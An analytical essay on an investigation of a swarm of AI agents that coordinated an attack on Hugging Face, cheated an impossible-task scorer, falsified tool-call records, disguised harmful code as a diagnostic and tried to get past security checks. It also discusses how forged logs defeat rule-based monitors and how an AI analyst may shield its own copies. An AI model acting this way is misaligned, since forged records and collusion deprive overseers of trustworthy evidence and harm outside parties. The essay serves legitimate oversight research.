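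Together, these facts explain much of the agents' behavior, even if the agents had no collective aim. If developers train an agent to persist and to work with others, then give it an impossible task and a service where it can see other agents at work, it will probably ask them for help and help them in return.

This explanation differs from the hypothesis that copies of one model merely share a habit. The agents assigned work, voted on plans and arranged handovers, so they were certainly coordinating. Training would explain why they were so ready to coordinate. That is compatible with a group goal, just as explaining how somebody learned chess is compatible with saying that they want to win. The goal was more useful for predicting the next step. Someone who knew about the impossible tasks and the training might have expected some kind of cheating, but would hardly have expected agents that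 already had the answers to attack another company to study a scorer.

The agents may also have been obedient. Once they reached the board, they received requests from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues point out that they may have taken these as instructions. A quarter of the 100 joiners cited an assignment, and KAM1196A at first reasoned that it "should obey collective". An agent that does whatever its peers ask looks altruistic when they ask for a sacrifice. If a peer asked for something that would plainly set the group back, an obedient agent should comply, while one that cares about the group should object. The veto on the email shows that agents sometimes refused each other, though on ethical grounds.

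The blogger thezvi (2026) goes further in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* and argues that the agents acted roughly as functional decision theory predicts. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way it does, so copies should cooperate even when that leaves one of them worse off. That would explain the lack of free-riding. But the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is about fairness, peers and usefulness to the group, and it fits plain altruism or a trained habit of cooperation just as well.

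### Falsified records

The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their tool calls, so many of them wanted to change it. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so, or about 50% under a looser definition. Some made the record show a command that the computer had not run. Wijk and colleagues found false records in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total.

All the false records the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent use one to pass its task or hide a long series of actions. Agents also tried to change records of their past actions but apparently failed, at least until 13 July, the end of the period investigated.

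The agents' reasoning about these records was always about deceiving the scorer, not people. The investigators could check this interpretation against the agents' chain of thought. Agents trying to fool human readers would have reason to disguise it, but agents that cared only about the scorer would not if they assumed, as some seemed to, that the scorer didn't read it. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer.

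Attempts to deceive people were rare and mostly aimed at outsiders. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted harmful code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as a temporary diagnostic. Greenblatt (2026), in the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls a case of this kind representative of the most severe the search found. Agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

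Even so, records falsified for a scorer can mislead people too. Cotra notes that the agents' techniques would affect the transcripts a human might review, and they did affect the ones she was reading. They could also mislead a rule-based monitor. In the purchasing pipeline, the rule that forbids approval unless the reviewer has opened the quotes works only if the log is accurate, because a reviewer that could insert a false record of opening them would satisfy the rule without looking. When an agent can control part of the system that records its actions, a tool-call record is closer to the agent's own account than to independent evidence.

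Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that investigators could read in an agent's chain of thought that it planned to falsify a tool call, and then see an output that didn't match the command. A monitor with access only to the actions would have had evidence of the mismatch but not of the plan. Checking actions against the chain of thought would be less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is sparser. Records from computers the agents don't control, such as the logs of a server they contact, would be a better safeguard.

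Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they missed more extensive falsification, since good enough falsification would leave no sign in the transcript. They think this is unlikely because small tests are far from a perfect cover-up, and they would have expected to see some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes their search would have found those cases. The search had missed false records made by the board's founder, which they knew about from other work.

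### How far to trust the AI analysts

The inferences about motives depend on how accurately the model read the transcripts, and it made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the investigators discovered them only on their second-to-last day.

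GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which was a worse problem for inferring goals. When it described the harmful code submitted to Hugging Face, it did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The agent had approval from a board of other agents taking part in the same attack. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had the board's approval.

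Wijk and colleagues warn that an analyst with this bias might describe selfish or deceptive behaviour too kindly, making deception of humans look rarer than it was. They also warn that it might take the agents' talk of teams, owners and sacrifices at face value, making a disorderly crowd look like an organisation. The evidence for a group goal is therefore less secure than the message counts, which were based on text patterns.

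GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have. Mother Jones reported that one of them half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the model would sabotage this investigation, but he believes that assumption will probably be less safe in future ones. According to thezvi, Greenblatt's main conclusion was that nobody has good methods for understanding or overseeing what swarms of agents are trying to do.

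Some checks would be fairly easy. People could label the motives of a few dozen of the 100 joiners and measure how closely their labels matched the model's, as Cemri and colleagues did for their taxonomy of failures. The classification could also be repeated with a model from another company, which would be less likely to be biased towards copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither check would find passages that the first search missed.

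Agents also communicated in places that the investigators' copy of the board did not cover, and an unknown share of the transcripts broke off early. The investigators did not closely study what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, though an agent's final submission would be good evidence of what it had been working towards. If most of the agents submitted a disguised cheat, for example, that would support the inferred motive without relying on anything they wrote.

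### Objections to the scope and terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The agreement excluded earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, what worse things the agents might have done in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. The last exclusion matters most for understanding the agents' aims, because knowing how OpenAI had trained them to persist and collaborate would help show whether they cared about the group or had only learned to cooperate. Critics objected that three people with six days and a fixed list of questions could not properly investigate an incident of this size.

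Other critics did not consider the investigation independent. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. Critics also pointed out that outside researchers need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted it.

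To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they said their data was incomplete, and gave them over a thousand more transcripts. Without the last set, they would have missed the falsified tool calls and much of the evidence about how the agents organised themselves.

The investigators had no access to the model behind most of the attack, and more transcripts could not make up for that. OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, even by its own staff. The investigators therefore could not give new copies a task that was possible to complete, tell them that the scorer would accept any correct answer, or have a peer ask them for something that would harm the group.
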